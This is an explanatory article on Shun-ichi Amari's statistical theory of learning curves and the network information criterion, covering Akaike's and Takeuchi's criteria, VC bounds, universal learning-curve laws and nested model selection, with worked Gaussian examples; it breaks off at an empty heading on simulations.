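# Shun-ichi Amari's statistical theory of learning curves and the network information criterion

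## Generalization and Akaike's criterion before 1992

A learning curve shows how the average error of a trained machine changes with the number of training examples. In the early 1990s Shun-ichi Amari, a mathematical engineer at the University of Tokyo, worked out the shape of this curve for a large class of machines, including neural networks, with Noboru Murata and other colleagues. They also calculated how much lower a machine's error is on its training examples than on new ones, and used the result to derive the network information criterion (NIC), a rule for choosing the size of a network without holding back any data for testing.

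Amari had worked on learning machines since the 1960s. In *A Theory of Adaptive Pattern Classifiers* (1967), he studied classifiers that correct their weights step by step from examples, a method known as stochastic gradient descent. BIFOLD, an AI research institute in Berlin, credits him with the first algorithm to train multilayer networks this way, nearly twenty years before others rediscovered a similar method as backpropagation. He also founded information geometry, which uses differential geometry to study a family of probability distributions as a curved space (Kyoto Prize citation, *Shun-ichi Amari*, 2025).

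### Machines, teachers and two kinds of error

A parametric learning machine turns an input x into an output y in a way that depends on m adjustable numbers, collectively written θ. In a neural network these numbers are the connection weights and unit thresholds, and learning means adjusting them. A deterministic machine gives one fixed output f(x, θ) for each input, while a stochastic machine gives a probability distribution over outputs, p(y|x, θ). Adding random noise to the output of a deterministic network makes the network stochastic, so a theory of stochastic machines covers much of ordinary practice. In *Network Information Criterion*, Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994) use "machine" for one setting of θ and "model" for the family of machines that share an architecture.

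The examples come from a teacher, the true system that the machine should imitate. The teacher receives inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution and produces an output for each, possibly with noise. The learner is trained on t of these input-output pairs, without access to the input distribution or the teacher's rule. The model is faithful if some value of θ reproduces the teacher exactly. Otherwise it is unfaithful, and the best possible result is the machine in the family that comes closest to the teacher.

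Closeness is measured by a loss, a number for how bad the machine's answer is on one example. For networks the usual choice is half the squared difference between the machine's output and the teacher's. The training error is the average loss on the t training examples, and the generalization error is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. A researcher can compute the training error but wants to know the generalization error. Both depend on which examples are in the training set, so the theory averages over training sets of size t. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the learning curve as this average generalization performance plotted against t. They warn that neural network researchers often use the same name for a plot of error against the number of training steps. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity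 of Neural Networks*, add a second curve for the average training error, and much of the theory concerns the gap between the two curves.

That distance matters because of overfitting. Murata and colleagues introduce the problem with two networks, one with ten hidden units (the units between input and output) and one with a hundred, both trained on a thousand examples. The large network may do better on those examples but worse on new inputs. With ten inputs and one output, for example, the small network has 121 weights and thresholds and the large one has 1,201, which is more than the number of examples. Training adjusts these weights and thresholds partly to fit the teacher's rule and partly to fit accidents of the particular examples, such as noise in the outputs, which do not recur in new data.

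A network can also be too small. If ten units cannot express the rule, more data will not help, and the larger network may be the better choice despite its wasted parameters. Comparing training errors does not show which network is better, because extra units can only lower the minimum training error.

### Entropic loss, maximum likelihood and Fisher information

The mathematics is cleanest with one particular loss. The entropic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the machine gave to the output that occurred:

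loss = −log p(y|x, θ)

With natural logarithms, the entropic loss is 0.105 for a machine that gave probability 0.9 to what happened and 4.6 for one that gave it probability 0.01, so confident mistakes produce large losses. When the noise is Gaussian and of fixed size, the entropic loss is the squared error, rescaled and shifted by a constant, so ordinary network training is a special case. Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997), in *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, split the expected entropic loss into the teacher's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy is the unpredictability that would remain even for a learner who knew the teacher perfectly. The divergence measures how far the machine's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero only when they coincide. The learner can't change the entropy, so minimizing the expected loss means bringing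 the machine as close to the teacher as possible.

In practice the learner has only the training set, and minimizes the average entropic loss there. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this selects the setting under which the observed outputs were jointly most probable:

θ̂ = the θ that maximizes log p(y₁|x₁, θ) + … + log p(yₜ|xₜ, θ)

Statisticians call θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate. How near it lands to the best θ depends on how sharply the data discriminate between neighbouring settings, and Fisher information measures exactly this. It is the m × m matrix

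G = E[∇log p(y|x, θ) · ∇log p(y|x, θ)ᵀ]

where ∇ collects the derivatives with respect to the m parameters and E averages over inputs and outputs. If a small change in a parameter strongly alters the probability of typical outputs, a few examples pin that parameter down. If hardly anything changes, the estimate wanders. For a faithful model and large t, θ̂ follows a roughly normal distribution around the true value with covariance G⁻¹/t, provided that G has an inverse. Errors in the parameters therefore shrink like 1/√t. The expected loss is flat at its minimum and rises quadratically on either side, so the excess loss shrinks like the square of those errors, that is, like 1/t.

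The matrix G describes how much the gradient of the loss varies from one example to the next. A second matrix, Q, is the mean of the loss's second derivatives and describes the curvature of the expected loss around its minimum. G and Q are equal for a faithful model under entropic loss. They generally differ for other models and losses, and much of the later theory comes from distinguishing them.

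### The mean of a Gaussian from a hundred numbers

About the simplest learning problem there is has no input at all. The teacher emits numbers from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance 1. The model is the family of normal distributions with mean θ and variance 1, so it is faithful and m = 1. The entropic loss on a number y is

½ log 2π + ½(y − θ)²

and the constant ½ log 2π is about 0.919. The best setting is θ = μ. The squared term then averages ½, because the variance is 1, and the expected loss is 1.419. This is the teacher's entropy, the lowest expected loss on new numbers that any learner can reach.

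Suppose a learner sees t = 100 numbers. The maximum likelihood estimate is their sample mean ȳ. The Fisher information here is 1, so ȳ differs from μ by a random error with variance 1/t = 0.01. A new number also varies around μ, independently and with variance 1, so the difference between it and ȳ has variance 1.01. The expected generalization error is therefore 0.919 + ½(1.01), or 1.424.

On the training numbers the same error works in the learner's favour. For any set of numbers,

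average of (yᵢ − μ)² = average of (yᵢ − ȳ)² + (ȳ − μ)²

Over many training sets, the left side averages 1 and the last term averages 0.01, so the squared distance from the sample mean averages 0.99. The expected training error is 0.919 + ½(0.99), or 1.414. The sample mean is closer to the training numbers than the true mean is because the learner computed it from them.

So, on average, the training error is 0.005 below the best possible loss and the generalization error is 0.005 above it, a gap of 0.01, or 1/t. On a single set of a hundred numbers, the training error has a standard deviation of about 0.07, seven times the gap, so the effect would not be noticeable in one run. *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion* (Amari and Murata, 1993) later extended the symmetry of the two errors around the best possible loss to a very wide class of models.

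### Akaike's criterion

The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike built a rule for choosing between models on this gap. His 1974 paper, *A New Look at the Statistical Model Identification*, gives each fitted model the score

AIC = −2 × (log-likelihood at θ̂) + 2m

and prefers the model with the lowest score. Dividing by 2t turns the score into something more transparent: the training error plus m/t.

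The penalty estimates how much lower the model's error is on the data used to fit it than on new data. It does not come from a preference for simplicity. With one parameter, this gap was 1/t. With m parameters and large t, we can choose coordinates that make the Fisher matrix the identity. The errors in the parameter estimates are then independent, and each estimate behaves like the sample mean in the Gaussian example, adding 1/t to the gap.

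The Gaussian example also illustrates the rule. Suppose a second learner fixes θ = 0 instead of estimating it, so that m = 0. Estimating the mean lowers the training error by ȳ²/2, so training error alone always favours the bigger model. On new data, estimating lowers the average error only if the true mean μ is more than 0.1 from zero. Only then does the error added by fixing θ = 0, which is μ²/2, exceed the 0.005 that estimation adds on average. When μ is exactly 0.1 from zero, the training error drops by 0.01 on average, which equals AIC's penalty for one parameter.

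AIC's penalty is right on average but can still lead to the wrong model in a given case. AIC prefers the bigger model whenever the sample mean is more than 0.141 from zero. If the true mean is zero, chance alone produces a sample mean that far from zero about 16 per cent of the time, and the useless extra parameter then makes predictions worse. Akaike aimed for low expected loss on new data, which is compatible with some mistakes of this kind.

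AIC requires a faithful model, meaning one that can represent the true distribution, and a maximum likelihood fit. A neural network with, say, ten hidden units can rarely represent the true distribution exactly, and practitioners often add a regularization term to the loss, which penalizes complex machines and keeps the parameters within a reasonable range. NIC was meant to remove both restrictions.

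### Worst-case bounds and statistical mechanics

Other researchers were studying network size and sample size at the same time, with quite different tools. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) sought a guarantee that would hold for any distribution of examples and any learning algorithm. They measured a model's flexibility by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the model's machines can label with yes and no in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Baum and Haussler showed that a network of N threshold units, which output only yes or no, has a VC dimension of at most 2m log₂(eN), where m is the total number of weights and thresholds and e is the base of natural logarithms.

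If t is at least (32m/ε) ln(32N/ε), where ε is the tolerable error rate, and the network misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of the training examples, then it will almost certainly misclassify at most a fraction ε of new ones. They also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, any algorithm given fewer than roughly m/ε examples will sometimes fail on some distribution. Without the constants and logarithms, both results suggest about ten examples per weight for 90 per cent accuracy, a rule of thumb that engineers already used.

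With its constants included, the formula requires about 316,000 examples for the 121-parameter network described earlier, rebuilt from threshold units, whereas the rule of thumb suggests 1,210. Baum and Haussler called their constants crude and expected the true ones to be closer to 1. Even with better constants, a bound that must hold for the worst distribution gives little information about the distribution at hand. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues point out in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that VC bounds give no information when t is smaller than the VC dimension, although networks trained on handwritten characters sometimes generalized well from considerably fewer examples than they had weights. Some learning curves also drop suddenly at a particular sample size, and no choice of constant gives a VC bound that shape. An upper bound on the error is also of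 limited use for choosing between ten and a hundred hidden units, because the network with the lower bound may not have the lower error.

Levin, Tishby and Solla (1990) used statistical physics to study average generalization in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks*. They considered all networks of one architecture at once and gave each a probability proportional to exp(−β × its total training loss), which physicists call a Gibbs distribution. Networks that fit the examples better get more weight, and the inverse temperature β sets how much more. They could then calculate the probability of predicting a new example correctly, averaged over all these networks, and follow it as the number of training examples t grew. They also used this probability to select an architecture for a test problem, so their theory was relevant to choosing network size.

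The hard step is averaging over training sets. Probabilities must add up to one, so the calculation contains a normalizing sum that depends on the training set, and the theory requires the average of that sum's logarithm. The annealed approximation replaces this with the logarithm of the average. Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992) rederived the theory without the physics in *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*. They tested the approximation on a problem similar to the Gaussian example, estimating a constant from noisy measurements, and it agreed with conventional statistics when there were many measurements. They also trained a network of 20 neurons 5,000 times on random sets of 40 samples and found the predicted errors qualitatively correct. This evidence is encouraging but modest, and they had no experience with problems of more than about 50 unknown parameters.

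Physicists also had a more exact technique, the replica method, but it depends on exchanging two limits, a step that, as Haussler and colleagues remark, nobody had rigorously justified. Their own version of the physicists' approach is rigorous, but it requires knowledge of the input distribution, which someone choosing between two networks from a set of examples does not have. Akaike's penalty requires only the number of parameters, m, and the number of examples, t, and Amari's group started from that penalty.

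## Amari's learning-curve laws of 1992 and 1993

Akaike's argument requires a likelihood that changes smoothly with the parameters. A deterministic machine that sorts inputs into two classes has no such likelihood, because a single wrong answer makes it zero. For these machines Amari first turned to the physicists' methods. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, used a Bayesian approach and the annealed approximation to work out how the probability of a wrong decision falls when t is large. They found four types:

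| Machine | Teacher's answers | Correct parameters | Error for large t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Noiseless | A single point | a/t |
| Deterministic | Noiseless | A region with positive volume | a/t² |
| Deterministic | Noisy | | a/√t |
| Stochastic | Noisy | | c + a/t |

The constants a and c vary from problem to problem. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about three times as many examples under the 1/t² law, ten times as many under 1/t, and a hundred times as many under 1/√t.

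### The shrinking set of consistent machines

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability distribution over all parameter settings. If the teacher is noiseless, each example eliminates every setting that gives the wrong answer on it and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The volume that remains after t examples, Zₜ, is the total prior probability of the settings that agree with all of them. *Geometry of admissible parameter region in neural learning* describes the set of remaining settings as a polyhedron, generally with curved faces, that shrinks as examples accumulate.

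If the learner picks one of the surviving machines at random, that machine answers the next example correctly with probability Zₜ₊₁/Zₜ, because Zₜ₊₁ is the volume of the survivors that give the right answer. The learning curve therefore depends on how fast the volume shrinks.

A setting θ that disagrees with the teacher on a fraction e(θ) of inputs survives t independent examples with probability (1 − e(θ))ᵗ, which is roughly exp(−t·e(θ)). When only one setting is correct, e(θ) usually grows in proportion to the distance from it, because moving a boundary slightly changes the answers on a strip of inputs as wide as the distance moved. Most survivors then lie within about 1/t of the correct setting in each of the m directions, so the average volume is proportional to 1/tᵐ. Each average is about 1 − m/t times the one before, which gives an error of m/t.

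The 1/t² law applies when many settings are exactly right. Suppose the machine is a threshold between 0 and 1, the teacher's threshold is 0.5, and no inputs ever fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Every threshold in that range is then correct. The surviving volume doesn't shrink to zero but settles towards the volume V of the correct region, with a shell of wrong settings around it whose thickness is about 1/t. The average volume is V + b/t for some constant b, and the error is

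(b/t − b/(t + 1))/V ≈ b/(Vt²)

One factor of 1/t is the chance of picking a wrong setting, and the other is the error rate of a wrong setting that still fits all t examples. The number of parameters affects b but not the exponent.

Both calculations use the annealed approximation. The true error involves the average of the ratio Zₜ₊₁/Zₜ, where Zₜ is the normalizing sum, but the approximation replaces this with the ratio of the averages. This doesn't matter if the volume is nearly the same for every training set, as it is when the volume settles at V. With a single correct setting, however, the volume can differ several-fold between training sets of the same size, no matter how large they are. The approximation then still gives the correct power of t, but the coefficient may be wrong.

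### Noisy teachers and the 1/√t law

The annealed approximation is less reliable when the teacher is noisy. No machine can predict noisy answers perfectly, so an error measured against them would include a constant term. The 1/√t law has no such term, so the error it describes must be disagreement with the teacher's underlying rule.

Such a law can arise when the boundary between two classes is blurred. Near the best boundary, the two answers are almost equally likely, so moving the machine's boundary a distance s away raises the probability of a wrong prediction only in proportion to s². In an averaged calculation, the penalty on a setting after t examples is about ts², so most of the weight falls on settings with s of order 1/√t. The fraction of inputs on which the machine disagrees with the best boundary therefore falls as 1/√t.

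Kabashima and Shinomoto (1992), in *Learning Curves for Error Minimum and Maximum Likelihood Algorithms*, studied the same kind of problem but found that the excess prediction error falls as t^(−2/3) for a learner that chooses the boundary with the fewest training mistakes. The averaged calculation leaves out the random variation in the number of mistakes. About ts training examples lie between two boundaries a distance s apart. Their answers are nearly random, so chance alone changes the difference in mistakes by about √(ts). The better boundary is expected to make only about ts² fewer mistakes. This advantage exceeds the random variation once s is larger than about t^(−1/3), and squaring that distance gives the excess error of t^(−2/3).

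At t = 1,000, ignoring constants, the machine would disagree with the best boundary on 10 per cent of inputs, and its excess prediction error would be 1 per cent. The 1/√t law gives 3 per cent, so the exponent 1/2 is wrong for this learner on either measure of error.

The choice of learning algorithm also matters. Kabashima and Shinomoto found that with maximum likelihood, the excess error falls as 1/t if the model is faithful. If the model is unfaithful, the boundary generally settles in the wrong place and the error approaches a worse limit. The difference from that limit shrinks as 1/√t and can have either sign. Around a misplaced boundary, one answer is more likely than the other, so a small random shift s changes the error in proportion to s instead of s².

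Their t^(−2/3) law was for a one-dimensional problem, and Györgyi and Tishby's earlier replica calculation for many dimensions had given a different exponent. The replica method introduces many copies of the learner, and the earlier calculation had been simplified by treating all pairs of copies as equivalent. Uezu and Kabashima (1996), in *Asymptotic behaviour in learning from stochastic examples*, traced the conflict to this simplification. When they allowed the copies to fall into groups, the result agreed with the one-dimensional law.

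For a finite set of machines whose best member has error ε_min, Haussler and colleagues rigorously bounded the excess error by the sum of a term proportional to √(ε_min/t) and a term proportional to 1/t. If the best machine is perfect, the first term vanishes and the bound falls as 1/t. Otherwise, the bound falls as 1/t at first and later slows to 1/√t, which gives the exponent 1/2. This is only an upper bound, and the actual excess error can fall much faster.

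They illustrated this with a single-layer network whose weights can only be +1 or −1, trained by a teacher whose inputs contain Gaussian noise. Their crudest bound on its learning curve falls as 1/√t. Estimating more accurately how often each choice of weights disagrees with the best one improves the bound to t^(−2/3). Counting how many choices of weights have each level of error gives 1/t instead, and using both refinements gives 1/t², ignoring logarithmic factors in the last two cases. All four bounds apply to the same network, so the exponent 1/2 here results only from using so little information in the bound.

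Haussler and colleagues also proposed a general scheme to complete the classification that Amari and others had suggested. It uses a single exponent x that combines the number of nearly optimal machines with how often they disagree with the best one. When x is below 2, the excess error falls as t^(−1/(2−x)), and when x is above 2, the error drops suddenly to its minimum. Learning curves therefore come in more than four types. However, the scheme covers finite sets of machines that grow with the number of examples, and Haussler and colleagues warn that the exponents may differ for a network of fixed size. For a fixed, continuously adjustable machine, the evidence against the 1/√t law is Kabashima and Shinomoto's calculation.

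### The universal theorem for noiseless machines

Amari next removed the annealed approximation from the noiseless case by switching to entropic loss. He showed that for any noiseless two-class machine with m adjustable parameters, the expected entropic loss on a new example approaches m/t, regardless of the machine's architecture. He announced the result at a conference in June 1992, in *Universal property of learning curves under entropy loss*, and published the journal version, *A universal theorem on learning curves*, in 1993.

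The loss here belongs to a learner who keeps all the surviving settings and lets them vote, weighted by the prior. This learner gives the correct answer probability Zₜ₊₁/Zₜ, so the entropic loss is

−log(Zₜ₊₁/Zₜ) = log Zₜ − log Zₜ₊₁

The average loss is now the average of log Zₜ minus the average of log Zₜ₊₁, so there is no ratio to approximate. For large t, the surviving region is about 1/t wide in each direction, so we can write Zₜ = W/tᵐ. The factor W depends on the architecture and varies randomly with the training set, but its distribution stops changing as t grows. The average of log W therefore cancels in the subtraction, leaving m·log((t + 1)/t), or about m/t.

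An exact check is possible when the learner has to find an unknown threshold between 0 and 1. The teacher answers yes to inputs above the threshold and no to inputs below it. The threshold and the inputs are all uniformly distributed. After t examples, the learner knows only that the threshold lies in the gap between the largest input marked no and the smallest marked yes. The t inputs and the threshold are t + 1 random points, which cut the interval into t + 2 pieces with an average length of 1/(t + 2). The gap consists of the two pieces on either side of the threshold, so its average length is 2/(t + 2).

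A new input outside the gap produces no loss, since all surviving thresholds classify it the same way. If the input divides the gap in the proportions u and 1 − u, the expected loss is −u log u − (1 − u) log(1 − u), which averages ½ over all positions in the gap. The expected entropic loss is therefore ½ × 2/(t + 2) = 1/(t + 2), which approaches m/t with m = 1.

The misclassification rate depends on which threshold the learner picks. Two random points in a gap are on average a third of its length apart, so a randomly chosen surviving threshold misclassifies a new input with probability 2/(3(t + 2)). The midpoint is on average a quarter of the gap's length from the true threshold, so its probability is lower, at 1/(2(t + 2)). The entropic loss does not depend on this choice, because it is computed from the whole gap. The annealed approximation uses the ratio of average surviving volumes, which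 overestimates the error rate of the random threshold. The average volume is 2/(t + 2), so the approximation gives 1/(t + 3), about one and a half times the true rate when t is large.

For more complicated machines, the coefficient of the misclassification rate also depends on the shape of the surviving region. *Geometry of admissible parameter region in neural learning* uses a duality between this region and the convex hull of the examples to derive upper and lower bounds on the error of linear two-class machines. The universal theorem gives a simpler upper bound. Since −log u is never less than 1 − u, the error rate of a randomly chosen survivor cannot exceed the expected entropic loss, so for large t it is at most about m/t for every architecture. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, including Manfred Opper and Robert Schapire, also used the expected information from a new example to derive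 upper and lower bounds on the error rates of random survivors and the optimal Bayesian vote.

Opper and David Haussler generalized the theorem in 1995 in *Bounds for Predictive Errors in the Statistical Mechanics of Supervised Learning*. They showed that, under mild conditions, the information gained from a new example falls as d/t. The dimension d describes how quickly the volume of rules within a given distance of the true rule shrinks as that distance shrinks. For noiseless two-class machines, d is usually the number of parameters.

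### Amari and Murata's law for stochastic machines

Ordinary networks are trained on noisy data, and for them the relevant curve is c + a/t. Amari and Murata determined both constants under entropic loss, again without the annealed approximation, and found a matching law for the training error:

generalization error = H₀ + m*/(2t)

training error = H₀ − m*/(2t)

Here H₀ is the teacher's entropy and m* is the effective number of parameters. Both laws follow from a Taylor expansion. Let L(θ) be the expected loss on a new example and Lₜ(θ) the average loss on the t training examples. The best parameter θ₀ minimizes L, and the learner's estimate θ̂ minimizes Lₜ. The result depends on two matrices evaluated at θ₀, the covariance G of the loss gradient and the mean Q of the loss's second derivatives.

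The first step is to find how far θ̂ is from θ₀. The gradient of Lₜ is zero at θ̂. Expanding it around θ₀ gives

θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ −Q⁻¹∇Lₜ(θ₀)

The gradient on the right is an average over t independent examples. Its mean is zero, because θ₀ minimizes the expected loss, and its covariance is G/t. The error in the parameters therefore has covariance Q⁻¹GQ⁻¹/t. This error grows with the noise in the gradients, measured by G, and shrinks as the curvature of the loss, measured by Q, increases.

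The second step converts this distance into loss. The expected loss is flat at θ₀, so the leading term is quadratic:

L(θ̂) ≈ L(θ₀) + ½(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀQ(θ̂ − θ₀)

Averaging the last term over training sets gives ½ tr(Q·Q⁻¹GQ⁻¹)/t, where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This simplifies to m*/(2t), with

m* = tr(GQ⁻¹)

For the training error, the expansion starts from θ̂, where Lₜ is flat:

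Lₜ(θ₀) ≈ Lₜ(θ̂) + ½(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀQ(θ̂ − θ₀)

The left side averages to L(θ₀), because θ₀ does not depend on the training examples. The quadratic term is the same as before, so the average training error is L(θ₀) − m*/(2t). The two curves are symmetric about L(θ₀) because both expansions have the same quadratic term. In the first it is the rise in L from its minimum at θ₀ to θ̂, and in the second it is the rise in Lₜ from its minimum at θ̂ to θ₀.

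If the model is faithful, L(θ₀) equals H₀, and the matrices G and Q are equal. The second derivative of −log p is the product of its gradient with itself, minus the second derivative of p divided by p. When the outputs follow p, the last term averages to the second derivative of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always 1. Then GQ⁻¹ is the identity matrix and m* = m. *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, by Amari, Murata and colleagues, describes this case geometrically. With distances measured by the Fisher matrix, the squared distance between the estimate and the true parameter averages m/t, and the excess loss is half of this.

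In an unfaithful model, the constant in both laws is the loss of the best available machine, which is higher than the teacher's entropy, and m* can be larger or smaller than m. If the learner in the Gaussian example assumes a variance of 1 but the true variance is 4, the loss has a gradient with variance 4 and a second derivative of 1, so m* = 4 although the model has only one parameter. If the true variance is ¼, m* is ¼. The expansion does not use the logarithm, and Murata and colleagues applied the same approach to a general loss with a regularization term.

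In the faithful case, the 121-parameter network trained on a thousand examples would have an average generalization error about 0.06 above the teacher's entropy and a training error about 0.06 below it. The law holds only when t is large compared with m, so it gives no such estimate for the 1,201-parameter network. It also requires Q to be invertible, and Q is not invertible when a network has redundant units.

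The excess loss is m/(2t) for a faithful stochastic machine but m/t for a noiseless two-class machine. The difference comes from the shape of the loss near the best parameter setting. With noise, the loss rises quadratically and t examples locate each parameter to within about 1/√t, so the plausible settings occupy a volume proportional to 1/t^(m/2). Without noise, the boundary is sharp, the loss rises linearly, and the volume is proportional to 1/tᵐ. One more example reduces the logarithm of the volume by about m/(2t) with noise and m/t without it, and this reduction is the Bayesian learner's average excess loss. The noiseless learner therefore has the larger excess loss even though it locates the parameters far more precisely. A machine consistent with noiseless examples also has zero training error at every t, so its training curve can't be used to estimate its performance on new inputs.

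Amari and Murata obtained similar laws for Bayes and Gibbs learning. A Bayes learner averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by their posterior probability, which combines the prior with the fit to the data. For a faithful model and large t, its training and generalization errors match those of maximum likelihood to order 1/t. A Gibbs learner draws one setting at random from the posterior. This setting scatters around θ̂ about as widely as θ̂ scatters around θ₀, which doubles the excess loss, so the generalization error is H₀ + m/t. The random draw also raises the training error by m/(2t), to H₀. The gap between the two errors is m/t for all three learners.

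## The network information criterion and its tests, 1991 to 1997

On average, the generalization error exceeds the training error by m*/t, the difference between the two learning-curve laws. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari used this gap to correct the training error. They announced the resulting criterion in a short paper in 1991 and published the full version in 1994:

NIC = Lₜ(θ̂) + tr(ĜQ̂⁻¹)/t

The first term is the training error and the second estimates m*/t. The hats on G and Q mean that both matrices come from the training set, because the user does not know the true distribution of the examples. To score one network, the user takes four steps:

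1. Train the network on all t examples until the training error reaches a minimum.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each example at the trained weights. The covariance matrix of these gradients is Ĝ.
3. Average the second derivatives of the loss over the same examples to get Q̂.
4. Multiply Ĝ by the inverse of Q̂, add up the diagonal entries, divide by t and add the training error.

The user repeats this for each candidate number of hidden units and keeps the network with the lowest score. Every example contributes to training. Each matrix has m² entries, about 15,000 for the 121-parameter network and 1.4 million for the 1,201-parameter one.

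### A Gaussian with the wrong variance

Suppose a learner fits a normal distribution with variance fixed at 1 to 100 numbers whose variance is 4. Then Ĝ is about 4 and Q̂ is 1, so NIC adds a penalty of about 4/100 = 0.04 to the training error, while AIC adds 0.01.

A direct calculation shows that AIC's correction is too small. The sample mean now has variance 4/100 = 0.04, so the expected training error is 0.919 + ½(4 − 0.04) = 2.899 and the expected generalization error is 0.919 + ½(4 + 0.04) = 2.939. The gap is 0.04, and AIC corrects for only a quarter of it.

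The difference affects which model the learner chooses. Suppose the alternative is again to fix the mean at zero. Using AIC, the learner still estimates the mean when the sample mean is more than 0.141 from zero, whereas using NIC, the learner does so only when the distance is more than about 0.283. If the true mean is zero, the learner keeps the useless parameter about 48 per cent of the time with AIC and about 16 per cent with NIC. AIC's error rate is also about 16 per cent when the model is faithful.

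### Takeuchi's criterion and Moody's effective number of parameters

For a faithful model under entropic loss, m* equals m, so NIC is AIC divided by 2t. NIC also applies to unfaithful models, to any smooth loss and to losses with a regularization term. Some of this was already known. The statistician Kei Takeuchi had published a correction of AIC for unfaithful models in Japanese in 1976:

TIC = −2 × (log-likelihood at θ̂) + 2 tr(ĜQ̂⁻¹)

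Under entropic loss without regularization, NIC is TIC divided by 2t, so TIC gives the same answer in the Gaussian example.

A learner could avoid the error in that example by estimating the variance as well as the mean. Shibata (1989), in *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection*, worked out TIC for this two-parameter model. The effective number of parameters is ½ + κ/2, where κ is the fourth central moment of the data divided by the squared variance. For normal data κ is 3, which gives the expected two parameters. For a double-exponential distribution, which has heavier tails, κ is 6 and the model has 3.5 effective parameters. TIC's penalty is larger in this case because extreme values make the estimated variance less stable.

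Shibata also proved that, for large samples, TIC is equivalent to leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the model t times, each time testing it on the one example left out. AIC has this property only when the model is faithful. TIC requires only one fit, which saves much computation when each fit means training a network. *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* (2024) uses this connection to adapt NIC to data that come in clusters.

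Regularization also had a precedent in Shibata's extension of TIC to penalized likelihood. He used the resulting criterion, which he called RIC, to choose both the model and the strength of the penalty. In a test on a hundred noisy points, TIC and AIC selected a fifth-degree polynomial, while RIC selected a fourth-degree one with a small penalty. He considered even the fourth degree too high, though the penalty compensated for it. Murata and colleagues added an extension to losses that need not come from a likelihood and an analysis of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

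Using squared error, Moody (1991) had found in *The Effective Number of Parameters* that the expected test error exceeds the expected training error by about 2σ²p/t, where σ² is the effective noise variance and p the effective number of parameters. The factor 2 appears because Moody did not halve the squared error. With halving, a faithful network with additive noise has G = σ²Q, so NIC's penalty is σ²m/t. Murata and colleagues showed that NIC reduces to Moody's criterion when the noise is additive. The trace m* is a pure count of parameters only under entropic loss, and under squared error it also contains the noise variance.

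Weight decay, a common regularization method, shows why the effective number of parameters can be smaller than m. It adds (α/2)|θ|² to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero. The extra gradient is the same for every example, so it leaves G unchanged, but it adds α to the curvature in every direction. If the decay is weak enough to leave the residuals close to the noise, a direction with curvature q counts as q/(q + α) of a parameter. With α = 0.1, a direction with curvature 10 counts as 0.99 and one with curvature 0.01 counts as 0.09. The data barely determine the weights along the second direction, so decay holds them near zero there and they fit little noise.

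### The cost of a constant learning rate

The derivation of NIC assumes that training reaches θ̂, the weights that minimize the training error. Stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate ε never quite reaches θ̂, because each update follows the gradient of one randomly chosen example. The weights keep moving around θ̂, and Murata and colleagues calculated how much this movement increases the error.

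Let C be the covariance of the weights around θ̂. Each update adds about ε²G to C, and the curvature of the loss removes about ε(QC + CQ). In equilibrium these balance, so QC + CQ = εG. The resulting excess loss is ½ tr(QC), which equals ε tr(G)/4.

In the variance-4 example, a learning rate of ε = 0.01 raises the loss by 0.01. A smaller learning rate reduces this increase, but more examples do not. The training error and the generalization error rise by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change, and neither does NIC's penalty. The analysis assumes that training starts close enough to the best setting to avoid poor local minima.

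### Why the models should be nested

The gap m*/t is an average over training sets, but a user has only one. For a single training set, the relation is approximately

L(θ̂) = Lₜ(θ̂) + m*/t + U/√t

where U is a random number with mean zero. It arises because the best machine's average loss on t examples differs from its expected loss. In the variance-4 example, U/√t has a standard deviation of 0.28, seven times the penalty of 0.04. A larger sample makes the ratio worse, since the penalty shrinks faster than the noise. With 10,000 examples the noise is 70 times the penalty.

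Murata and colleagues therefore restricted NIC to nested models, in which each model contains the smaller ones. A network with ten hidden units is a special case of one with eleven, because setting the extra unit's weights to zero removes its effect. (G and Q degenerate in this case, which drew an objection in 1993.) If ten units are enough, both models have the same best machine and therefore the same U, which cancels when the user compares their scores. If ten units are far too few, the difference in expected loss is much larger than U/√t and decides the comparison.

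Between these extremes the noise cancels only partly. Suppose the true mean in the Gaussian example is 0.2, where estimating it and fixing it at zero give equal expected losses on new data. The difference between the two noise terms then has a standard deviation of 0.04, as large as the penalty. NIC will often choose different models on different training sets, but the two models are about equally good.

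U generally does not cancel between networks of different kinds, such as a multilayer perceptron and a radial basis function network. Murata and colleagues credited Takeuchi with pointing this out and complained that few users of AIC knew it. Many statisticians disagree and consider AIC suitable for comparing non-nested models. Cavanaugh and Neath (2019), in *The Akaike information criterion*, recommend it for this purpose and quote Burnham and Anderson's widely used textbook, which calls this a substantial advantage over traditional hypothesis tests.

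The disagreement over non-nested models is smaller than it looks. If one model's expected loss is lower by a fixed amount, the noise falls below that difference as the sample grows, and AIC or NIC will find the better model whether or not the two are nested. If the expected losses are close, the choice depends mostly on noise and the penalty hardly matters. Held-out data have the same problem, since an average over a finite test set is also noisy. A user can estimate the noise from how much the difference between the two models' losses varies across examples, and ignore NIC differences smaller than that estimate.

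### Simulations of the learning curve

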